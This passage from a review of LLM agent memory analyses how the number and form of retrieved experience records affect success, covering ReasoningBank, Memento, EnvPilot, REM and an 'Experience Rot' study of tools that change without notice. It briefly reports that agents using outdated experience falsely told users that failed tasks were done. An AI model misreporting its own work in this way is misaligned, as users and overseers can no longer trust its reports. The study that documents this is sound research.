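Li, Wang and colleagues had a model write a note for every new task, which takes an extra model call each time. Other systems distil each trajectory once, soon after the attempt ends, and reuse the short record for later tasks. Two of these systems, ReasoningBank and EnvPilot, retrieve few records by default (one and ten, respectively), and their developers report that success falls when the agent reads more. This is despite the fact that hundreds of such records would fit into a 200,000-token window, and that many short exemplars beat a few long ones on single-answer questions.

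### From a trajectory to a record

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) turns each attempt at a task into at most three strategy notes. The agent starts with no notes and works through a benchmark one task at a time. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, then writes notes on why the attempt worked or how to avoid the mistake next time. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation, and should apply beyond the website or request it came from.

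In one WebArena task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase in a shop. Without notes, it looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With notes from earlier tasks, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) store cases, each made up of a task, the plan for it and a flag for success or failure. Their agent has two parts. A planner, GPT-4.1, splits a question into subtasks, and an executor, usually o4-mini, carries them out by searching the web, reading pages and running code. Only the planner sees the cases. An invented case might look like this:

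- Task: Which of these two novelists was born first?
- Plan: Find the first novelist's date of birth. Find the second's. Compare them.
- Result: success

The case leaves out the searches and the pages they returned.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EnvPilot*, store even smaller pieces. Their agent sets up software projects, which means installing whatever a project needs before its tests can run. Each record covers one problem:

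- Problem: The shared library libgcc_s.so.1 was missing, so Rust's build tool failed.
- Solution: The Rust toolchain depends on the libgcc package, which has to be installed.
- Command: `apk add libgcc`

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 667 of these records from 781 earlier trajectories. The pool contained nothing from the projects in the test set, and it stayed fixed during the tests.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured what distilling adds. They kept the retrieval method the same and changed only what the agent stored. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 684 WebArena tasks:

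| Stored after each task | Success | Steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 9.7 | 50,800 |
| Whole successful trajectories | 42.1% | 9.2 | 58,500 |
| Reusable routines from successful trajectories | 44.1% | 9.0 | 59,400 |
| Strategy notes | 48.8% | 8.3 | 53,100 |

The notes raised success by 8.3 points, about three standard errors, while whole trajectories raised it by 1.6 points, less than one standard error. Even counting the tokens spent judging attempts and writing the notes, they used only 4% more tokens than no memory, because the agent finished in fewer steps. Some of their advantage comes from failed attempts, since success on the shopping tasks was 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures.

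### Success at each number of records

Ouyang and colleagues varied k on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. k is the number of earlier attempts whose notes the agent receives, and at k = 4 it can receive up to twelve notes.

| ReasoningBank | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.0% | 49.7% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 44.4% |
| Tasks solved | 73 | 93 | 86 | 85 | 83 |

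Zhou and colleagues tested Memento on 3,197 questions from seven question-answering datasets. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer matched the reference. The F1 score is a stricter measure than this judgment.

| Memento | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 72.2% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| F1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.9 |

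The best value is k = 4 on both measures, but a single case already gives 90% of the gain in correct answers.

The EnvPilot sweep used the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on 112 set-up tasks in nine programming languages. A task counts as solved if the project's tests run to the end, whether or not they pass. An LLM judge checks this, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 451 of 460 trajectories.

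| EnvPilot | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 64.29% | 68.75% | 75.00% | 74.11% | 71.43% |
| Tasks solved | 72 | 77 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Model calls per task | 30 | 28 | 28 | 29 | 27 |
| Tokens per task | 202,000 | 200,000 | 220,000 | 227,000 | 230,000 |

Going from 5 to 20 records added 30,000 tokens per task, or roughly 70 tokens per added record in each of about 28 calls. That is about the length of the libgcc example. Twenty records therefore take up about 1,400 tokens of the prompt, so token use is hardly a reason to show fewer. The ReasoningBank and Memento sweeps report only scores, not token counts.

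Records helped a weaker model more. With GPT-4o mini, the agent solved 27 of the 112 tasks without them and 52 with ten.

### Testing whether more records hurt

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional notes may conflict with each other or add noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in scores after ten records to information overload. Both explanations are plausible, but the drops are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

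EnvPilot solved four fewer tasks with 20 records than with ten. The standard error of a 75% success rate on 112 tasks is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 112) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 points, which is more than the whole fall of 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues also repeated two of the settings three times, which gives a direct measure of the noise:

| EnvPilot | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 72 tasks | 70 | 67 | 62.2% |
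| Ten records | 84 tasks | 78 | 87 | 74.1% |

Even at temperature 0, the number of tasks solved with ten records varied by nine between runs, and the 80 solved with 20 records falls within that range. The benefit of having records at all is much clearer, since the worst run with ten records beat the best run with none. Detecting a real drop of 3.6 points at two standard errors would take about 1,200 tasks at each setting, or about eleven runs of the 112 tasks.

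For ReasoningBank, the same calculation gives

√(0.497 × 0.503 / 187) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The fall from one attempt's notes to four is 5.3 points, or ten tasks. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be 5.2 points, so the fall would be about one standard error. The agent faced the same tasks each time, which can make a comparison more precise. A net loss of ten tasks would reach two standard errors if no more than 25 tasks changed their outcome in either direction, but the results don't show how many did.

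The scores fall at every step from one note to four, as they would if the notes interfered with each other. However, most of the drop comes between one and two, and the next two steps lose only one task and two tasks. The agent also writes its notes as it goes, so each value of k produces a different pool of notes. Sarukkai and colleagues found that pools from repeated runs differ in quality, which could explain some of the gap between k = 1 and k = 4.

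Picking the best k after the test makes a peak look more meaningful than it is. If several settings have the same true success rate, their measured scores will still differ by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averages about 2.1 standard errors for four settings and 2.5 for six.

| Sweep, without k = 0 | Standard error of one score | Gap between best and worst | Average gap from chance alone |
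|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, k = 1 to 4 | 3.7 points | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| EnvPilot, k = 5 to 20 | 4.1 points | 6.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Memento, k = 1 to 32 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |

In all three sweeps, the differences between settings are smaller than chance would produce on average. The last column is probably somewhat too high, because it treats every setting as a new sample of tasks. For EnvPilot, though, the three runs with ten records also had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so that estimate can't be far off.

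Memento gives the strongest evidence that retrieving more cases does no harm, because it used by far the most questions and 32 cases did as well as one. Its main results list 80.4% correct answers, 1.9 points above the best setting in the sweep, so other details of the set-up affected the score more than k did.

Zhang and Tsuda (2026) also report a nearly flat result in *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models*. Their agent, MatRecall, uses Qwen3.8-27B to make 22 kinds of prediction about materials, such as how strongly a crystal resists compression or which ingredients a synthesis needs. After each prediction, the agent receives the correct value and stores it in an episode with the question, the evidence it used, its prediction, the error and a short lesson.

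Zhang and Tsuda tried 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 episodes per question. Compared with two episodes, the median change in performance across the 22 tasks ranged from −2.8% at six episodes to +2.2% at eight, which looks more like noise than a trend. MatRecall also retrieves examples from a fixed library of training data, so additional episodes may add less.

Individual records can still do harm. Chen and colleagues describe a Python project that the agent set up with a plain install command when it had no records. With records, it first tried elaborate checks and clean-up steps, which can cause new failures. In their main comparison, ten records also lowered success on C and C++ projects from 68% to 60%, a difference of only two tasks out of 25.

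Misjudged attempts are unlikely to explain the fall in success, although retrieving more records makes the agent more likely to see one. ReasoningBank's judge classified 72.7% of attempts on the shopping tasks correctly. If its errors are independent, a prompt with notes from one attempt has a 27% chance of including a misjudged attempt, and a prompt with notes from four has a 72% chance. But when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, success was about the same for any accuracy between 70% and 90%.

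Another possible cause is the prompt's instruction to discuss, before every action, whether to use each note. With twelve notes, the agent writes a lot about the notes and little about the web page. Nobody has tested whether removing this instruction would change the result.

### Why the useful number differs

Even if the declines are noise, the gains seem to stop at different numbers of records. One case was nearly enough for Memento, while EnvPilot solved seven more tasks with ten records than with five. That seven-task difference is also within the noise, but there are good reasons to expect EnvPilot to need more records than Memento.

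One reason is how much of a task each record covers. An EnvPilot record deals with a single problem, and setting up a project often involves several. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent had to set up Nuxt, a web framework. It drew on at least five separate lessons:

- use a version manager to install Node.js;
- install version 20;
- use the package manager pnpm;
- build the project before running its tests;
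- install the missing browser files with a particular command.

Without records, the agent installed an outdated version of Node.js, never ran the build step and failed. A single record would have fixed only one of these problems.

A Memento case contains a plan for a whole question. The planner may also learn from it how to split up questions in general, because cases from unrelated datasets helped. Zhou and colleagues filled the pool with cases from four datasets and tested the agent on the other three. Retrieving four cases raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. If the planner mainly learns how to split up questions, it can learn that from one good case, and 31 more will add little.

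*EMR* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers medical exam questions with a group of agents acting as specialists from different hospital departments. Its library has three levels of records: general diagnostic principles, reusable patterns of reasoning, and individual patient cases. Retrieval starts with the principles and works down to the cases. When a new record closely resembles an old one, a model merges the two or discards the new one. With Qwen3-8B, the system averaged 81.1% on medical benchmarks, against 77.8% for MDAgents, a multi-agent system that keeps no records. In a library like this, the number of records retrieved, k, is a poor measure of coverage, because one principle may apply to hundreds of questions and one patient case to very few.

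The variety of the tasks also matters. ReasoningBank's shopping tasks all take place in one shop, so notes from a single similar task may cover most of what the agent needs. Its pool also starts small. On the tenth task, it holds notes from only nine attempts, and the fourth-closest may have little to do with the task. EnvPilot chooses from 667 records and handles projects in nine languages. It also retrieves before the agent has run anything, so its ten records are guesses about what could go wrong.

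In the EnvPilot sweep, the best k was 5 for Rust, 10 for Java, Go, Python and PHP, and 15 for C/C++ and JavaScript/TypeScript. Each of these groups has only 12 to 25 tasks, so one task changes a score by four to eight points. The differences are too uncertain to justify a separate k for each language.

MatRecall shows that the relevance of retrieved records can matter much more than their number. The agent's median improvement over a similar agent without episodes was 4.1% when the pool held no earlier case from the same group of materials or processes, and 20.2% when it held at least one. Varying k from 2 to 12 had a much smaller effect.

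### Better retrieval with short records

EnvPilot first has a model read the project's files and write several questions about problems that might come up, such as a conflict between two package managers. Each question retrieves its own ranked list of records. The agent then combines the lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a record e as

score(e) = Σ_i 1 / (rank_i(e) + 60)

where rank_i(e) is the record's position in the list for question i. A record that comes fifth in two lists scores 2/65 ≈ 0.031. One that comes first in a single list and appears in no other scores 1/61 ≈ 0.016. The method therefore prefers records that several questions point to.

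When Chen and colleagues replaced these questions with one search based on the project's own documentation, the agent solved 75 tasks with ten records, three fewer than in the weakest of the three full runs. It also solved 75 when they removed either the solution or the command from the records, so a record's content seems to matter about as much as how the agent finds it.

Memento also has a version in which a small neural network estimates how likely a case is to lead to a correct answer. Over five rounds of learning, this version scored only 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than the one that retrieves by similarity.

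Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, correct such estimates for how easy each task is. Their system, U-Mem, compares the agent's result with the records to its result without them:

r = S(with records) − S(without records)

For tasks with a checkable answer, S is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A task that the agent solves with or without the record gives r = 0, so easy tasks no longer make a record seem useful.

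U-Mem keeps an average usefulness μ and an uncertainty σ² for each record. After each use, it updates them with

μ_new = (σ² × r + v × μ) / (σ² + v)

σ²_new = σ² × v / (σ² + v)

where v is the assumed noise in a single result. Suppose a new record has μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.4, v is also 0.4, and the agent succeeds only with the record in its prompt, so r = 1. Then μ rises to (0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.55, and σ² halves to 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

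U-Mem ranks records by drawing a random value from each record's estimated range and combining it with the record's similarity to the task. New records have wide ranges, so they sometimes rank high enough for the agent to try them. Under a fixed ranking, a new record with a low starting score might never be tried.

The comparison requires a second attempt at each task while the system is learning, which would take a lot of extra computation for an agent that takes dozens of steps. Wu and colleagues report that U-Mem raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA by 14.6 points. Some of that gain may come from the records themselves, because when the agent fails, U-Mem asks stronger models for a correct solution and writes its records by comparing that solution with the failed attempt.

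## When exemplars do not help: strong coding agents and out-of-date experience

In most of the experiments so far, the first relevant exemplar raised success, and the open question was what more exemplars would add. Two studies from autumn 2026 describe cases where even the first can fail to help. In one, a capable coding agent received the record of a closely related bug fix. In the other, the agent's experience was correct at the time, but the tool had since changed.

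### Related bugs with a known match

Agents can reuse experience when fixing bugs in large software projects, because many bugs are related. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such bugs by following cross-references between GitHub issues (bug reports) and pull requests (proposed code changes), so each test task has a known related task in the pool. The smaller "Lite" version has 99 test tasks and a pool of 300 trajectories, all from 12 Python projects. An agent resolves a task if its change passes the tests for the bug and doesn't break any that passed before.

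Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the trajectories, and Zhu and colleagues did not remove failed attempts. A "matching" trajectory therefore comes from the right related task, but its fix may be wrong. They tested the same model on the 99 tasks:

| What the agent received | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% |
| Access to all trajectories | 26.3% |
| The matching trajectory | 27.3% |
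| Access to all summaries | 22.2% |
| The summary of the matching trajectory | 34.3% |

The summaries came from the end of each trajectory and averaged 217 tokens. The agent solved one more task when given the matching trajectory and eight more when given its summary. When the agent had to search the summaries itself, it found the matching one for only 36% of tasks and did worse than with no trajectory or summary.

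On the full benchmark of 376 test tasks, matching summaries raised the results of all five agents tested by 1.1 to 5.3 points. GPT-5.3 Codex, the strongest agent without summaries, gained 1.3 points.

### A matching trajectory that raised cost but not success

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues at Amazon and Yale (2026) ran the same 99 tasks with the same pool and model, but used their own agent, which could take up to 100 turns. They measured cost in weighted tokens, which count each output token five times and discount cached tokens according to the model's prices. Only the condition with nothing added has three runs in this table.

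| Added at the start | Length in tokens | Tasks resolved out of 99 | Weighted tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 23, 26 and 25 | 452,000 |
| Unrelated summary | 380 | 23 | 431,000 |
| Matching summary | 390 | 23 | 378,000 |
| Matching trajectory | 111,000 | 24 | 768,000 |

With the matching trajectory, the agent took 50 turns on average instead of 70, but cost rose by 70%. Three runs overflowed the context window, and 11 tasks ended with a code change that could not be applied, compared with seven without the trajectory. The agent's file reader returned about half of each trajectory, so the agent read around 54,000 tokens.

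The matching summary did not help either, although it had in Zhu and colleagues' test. The two experiments used different agents, which could explain this difference. Chance could also explain it, because the earlier gain of eight tasks is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two scores came from separate samples.

To see how much of the added text the agent used, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues counted the file paths and code names in it. They checked which of these appeared in the agent's own messages and commands, leaving out names that had also come up in its run without memory. A matching trajectory contained 68 such names on average, and the agent mentioned 18 of them (27%). It mentioned 46% of the names in a matching summary and 3% of those in an unrelated one.

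The count shows that the agent ignored most of a very long exemplar while using tokens to reread it. A low percentage does not mean that the agent took less in total from the trajectory than from a summary, since a summary contained only about nine names, and a mention does not show that the name helped.

For coding agents, short general lessons have also transferred better than trajectories. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5 mini agent three records retrieved from other coding benchmarks. Across six benchmarks, the agent solved 52.3% of tasks without records, 53.4% with trajectories and 56.0% with general lessons, counting the best of three attempts. On one task, it followed a trajectory's commands too closely and ran into an error, but succeeded when given a general lesson about inspecting the evaluation code first.

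### A 270-token document and a temporary record

REM, short for Reusable Experience Memory, turns each trajectory into a short document. A language model extracts details such as the files changed, the cause of the bug, the fix and the tests, and a program arranges them under four headings that follow the stages of the work. An invented document for a bug in a web form might look like this:

- Localise: The bug is in the code that fills the form's drop-down list.
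- Understand: A database query joins two tables, so the same choice comes back several times.
- Fix: Replace the join with a query that returns each choice once.
- Verify: Run the form tests and check that the list has no duplicates.

These documents average about 270 tokens. For each new task, REM finds the five documents closest to the bug report by embedding similarity, and a language model picks one. Using extraction fields that a model derived from nine sample trajectories, REM picked the matching document for 68.7% of tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best existing memory system in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The agent mentioned 69% of the names in the document when it received nothing else.

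REM also keeps a longer record of the edits and checks from the same trajectory, capped at 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens. It shows the agent this record only after the first failed test or check, which it treats as a sign that the agent is struggling. It ignores the agent's edits to test files when looking for this sign. The record stays in the prompt for one turn, while the short document stays for the whole task. REM places the record after the agent's history, so removing it leaves the cached beginning of the prompt unchanged.

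Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues ran several versions three times each, or 297 runs per version:

| What the agent received | Runs resolved | Share | Weighted tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 | 24.9% | 452,000 |
| Document only | 80 | 26.9% | 374,000 |
| Document, and the record at the first code edit | 75 | 25.3% | 423,000 |
| Document, and the record from the first failed check onwards | 74 | 24.9% | 353,000 |
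| Document, and the record for one turn after the first failed check (REM) | 82 | 27.6% | 374,000 |

REM resolved 20 runs that the agent failed without memory and failed 12 that the agent resolved without it, a net gain of eight. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time (p = 0.22). The gain is not statistically significant, although REM had a higher success rate in each of the three rounds.

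The evidence for lower token use is stronger. REM used 17% fewer weighted tokens, and its highest round, at 388,000 per task, used fewer than the lowest round without memory, at 443,000. The average time per task also fell, from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes. The token saving may not require REM's format, because the matching summary reduced token use by about as much in its single run.

Hiding the record until it was needed and then removing it seems to have prevented harm more than it improved success. Showing it early or leaving it in the prompt brought success back to about the level without memory. Agents given the temporary record succeeded in two more runs out of 297 than agents given the document alone, which is no evidence of a benefit. None of the differences between REM and the other ways of showing the record is statistically significant.

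The experiment compares exemplars of different forms and lengths, but every version used material from a single earlier task, so it does not test whether two or ten documents would work better than one. One short document was at least as good as a trajectory hundreds of times longer, and much cheaper.

### Five models, and losses for the strongest

The effect of memory also varied by model. The table shows the tasks resolved out of 99 in one run per setting:

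| Model | No memory | Retrieved document | Document and temporary record | Matching document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

The three weaker models solved one to four more tasks with the retrieved document. The two strongest solved fewer in every setting, even with the matching document, so poor retrieval does not explain the loss. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a document can guide an agent that needs direction but distract one that would have found the bug by itself.

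That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. All of a model's losses are measured against the same single run without memory, so a lucky baseline run would make every memory setting look worse. Opus 4.8 has the largest drop, at eight tasks, and repeating its baseline would be the simplest way to check it.

Agents also fail by chance on some tasks they usually solve. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on 9.7% of such tasks when it retried them without memory. The rate was similar or higher with several existing memory methods. But memory can also cause failures. A language-model judge examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved all three times without memory. It attributed 52% of them to a record that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. According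 to one such record, an ALFWorld task to look at an object under a lamp was finished once the object was next to the lit lamp.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) helped smaller models more than larger ones in the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families. But its comparison favours agents that have the skill, because a skill includes particular choices that a model without the skill would have no reason to make.

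AppWorld gives a different picture. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had agents extract one to three short lessons from each of their own trajectories and merge near-duplicates into guidelines. They then varied how many guidelines the agent received on the 168 normal tasks:

| Model | No guidelines | Smaller set | All guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
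| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 83.9% (19), 85.7% (47) | 89.3% (191) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 53.6% (24), 55.4% (about 29) | 51.2% (199) |

The stronger model kept improving as the number of guidelines grew, while the weaker one did best with a small selection. GPT-5.5 solved 92.3% of the tasks without guidelines and 95.2% with all 207 of its guidelines. Five of the six models were tested with their full sets, and none did worse than with no guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6 was not tested with its full set.

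This tests the effect of count more directly than REM does, although the items are short rules rather than worked examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 16 more tasks with all 191 guidelines than with none, well above the five-task difference that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise. gpt-oss-120b solved seven fewer tasks with all 199 guidelines than with about 29. Some of those 29 varied with the task, so the smaller set was also better matched to it.

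The two studies' results may differ because of what their records contain. An AppWorld guideline about reading every page of a list applies to many tasks because the apps stay the same. A document about one bug may not apply to the next bug, and it could lead a strong agent that trusts it to look in the wrong place.

### Correct experience for a slightly different task

A trajectory that is correct for one task can mislead an agent on a similar one. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) let an agent build up a pool from 200 ALFWorld tasks of the form "put a clean X in Y". The agent then solved 80.5% of new such tasks. When it had first worked through 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y", with no cleaning, it solved only 71.0%. On tasks that it could not solve without memory, the drop was 26.1 points.

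General lessons written from the same kinds of trajectories worked better when they came from both kinds of task, whereas the trajectories themselves worked worse. The agent solved 65.5% with lessons from the cleaning tasks alone and 72.0% with lessons from both kinds. The two formats did about equally well on the mixed pool, so the trajectories had an advantage only when the pool contained only tasks of the right kind.

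### Experience Rot: when a tool changes silently

Hu, Long and Wang changed the task and kept the environment the same, whereas Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, kept the task the same and changed the tool. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the field for an event's participants is named "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. In other cases, the same number has a different meaning, such as priority 1 being the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

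The changes produce no error messages. If an agent sends "attendees" to the version that expects "guests", the service accepts the request, ignores the field and stores an event without participants. The agent can find the mistake by reading the event back, and it can search the current documentation at any time.

An agent first completed a real task with one version. It then received a similar task on either the same version (valid experience) or the other one (out-of-date experience). A third group had no earlier task. A program checked what the service had stored. Across six models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, success rates were:

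| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field or value, described only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| A field or value, also listed in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| The meaning of a number, explained in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| The meaning of a number, not explained anywhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

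The last row shows why developers want agents to have experience. When the documentation gave only the range of a number, a valid earlier task raised success from 63% to 100%, and an out-of-date one lowered it to 23%. The second row is more surprising, because the agent's tool definition already listed the new field.

Agents with experience mostly stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of agents with experience did, whether or not that experience was valid. One model noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

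Success depended largely on whether the agent read the stored result back. When the tool definition was up to date, agents used the old form without checking the result in 184 runs, and 183 of these failed. In 97 other runs they used the old form but then read the stored result, and 94 of these succeeded after a correction. Qwen3.8-Flash read its result back every time and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never read it back and succeeded in 5% of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done.

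### One, three and ten earlier tasks

Xu, Yin and colleagues also varied the number of earlier tasks in the conversation, all of the same kind and all with successful trajectories.

| Earlier tasks | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 46% |
| 3 | 99% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% |

The standard errors for out-of-date experience are one to two points, so the decline is real. The longer prompt alone does not explain it, because agents given the same number of valid examples still succeeded almost every time. The share of agents that searched the documentation fell from 4% to 0%. Repeated examples made the agents more confident in a way of using the tool that no longer worked.

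This is one of the clearest measurements of harm from a larger k, but it applies to a special case. Every earlier task showed the same outdated usage, so each added exemplar repeated the same mistake. The experiment does not show what happens when old and new exemplars are mixed, as they would be in a pool that keeps growing after a change. It also could not show any benefit from more exemplars, because one valid exemplar already gave 100%.

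The ALFWorld trajectories with old commands were similarly harmful, but that experiment always used ten trajectories, so it could not show whether three would have done less harm.

### Conversation, notes, retrieved memory and skills

Agents do not always keep earlier tasks in the conversation, so Xu, Yin and colleagues tried three other forms of memory. They also changed the tasks to require memory. For example, the final request might mention "my review panel" when its members were named only in the earlier task. Agents without experience therefore succeeded 3% to 10% of the time.

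| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Out-of-date | Used the old form first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| A note it wrote, shown in full | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| The three best-matching entries from its note | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| A skill: a script it wrote, plus a note | 91% | 61% | 71% |

Out-of-date experience lowered success in every form, most of all when the conversation contained the whole earlier task. The agents usually still got the content right, such as the people to invite. The failures came from old field names and values, which appeared in 60% to 73% of the notes.

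Agents given notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents given the conversation. This may explain some of the difference, but Xu, Yin and colleagues did not test what caused it. Missing information alone does not explain the smaller loss with retrieved entries, because the entries contained what the agent needed in 90% of runs, and the loss in those runs was 18 points.

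### Remedies for out-of-date experience

The next table shows the results of attempts by Xu, Yin and colleagues to make agents with out-of-date experience more careful. In these tests, the earlier task was in the conversation and the documentation was complete. An agent with valid experience succeeded every time and used 2.9 model calls per task.

| Remedy | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
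| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice that the service had changed | 50% | 3.9 |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself next to the request | 99% | 2.9 |
| The documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |
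| A service that returns the stored result after every change | 79% | 4.6 |

The position of an instruction affected whether agents followed it. When the system prompt told agents to read the documentation, 98% did so for the earlier task but only 4% for the final one, and they succeeded less often than agents given no instruction. When the same instruction appeared next to the final request, every agent searched.

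Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. When it did not explain what a number meant, success stayed at 25% even with the instruction next to the request. Reading back the result raised success from 23% to 69%, but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared to 3.1 when the experience was valid. Asking for a documentation check also increased input tokens by 40% when the experience was still valid.

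Xu, Yin and colleagues did not test removing old experience from the prompt. Agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs with complete documentation, which gives an idea of what removal could achieve, at least when a task does not depend on information from an earlier one. But removal would require knowing that the tool had changed, and it would also discard experience that is still valid.

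Rewriting an exemplar for the current task can remove outdated details while keeping the rest. In an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, short notes listed the values that the agent had to look up again. Among the tasks with the most changed details, the notes reduced the share in which the agent reused an outdated value from 46.9% to 10.9%.

An exemplar can also teach an agent to check its work. Xu, Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that used the old version correctly and then read back the result. Agents copied both the outdated call and the check. They read back their own result in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. When the hand-written example left out the check, they read back their result in 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%.
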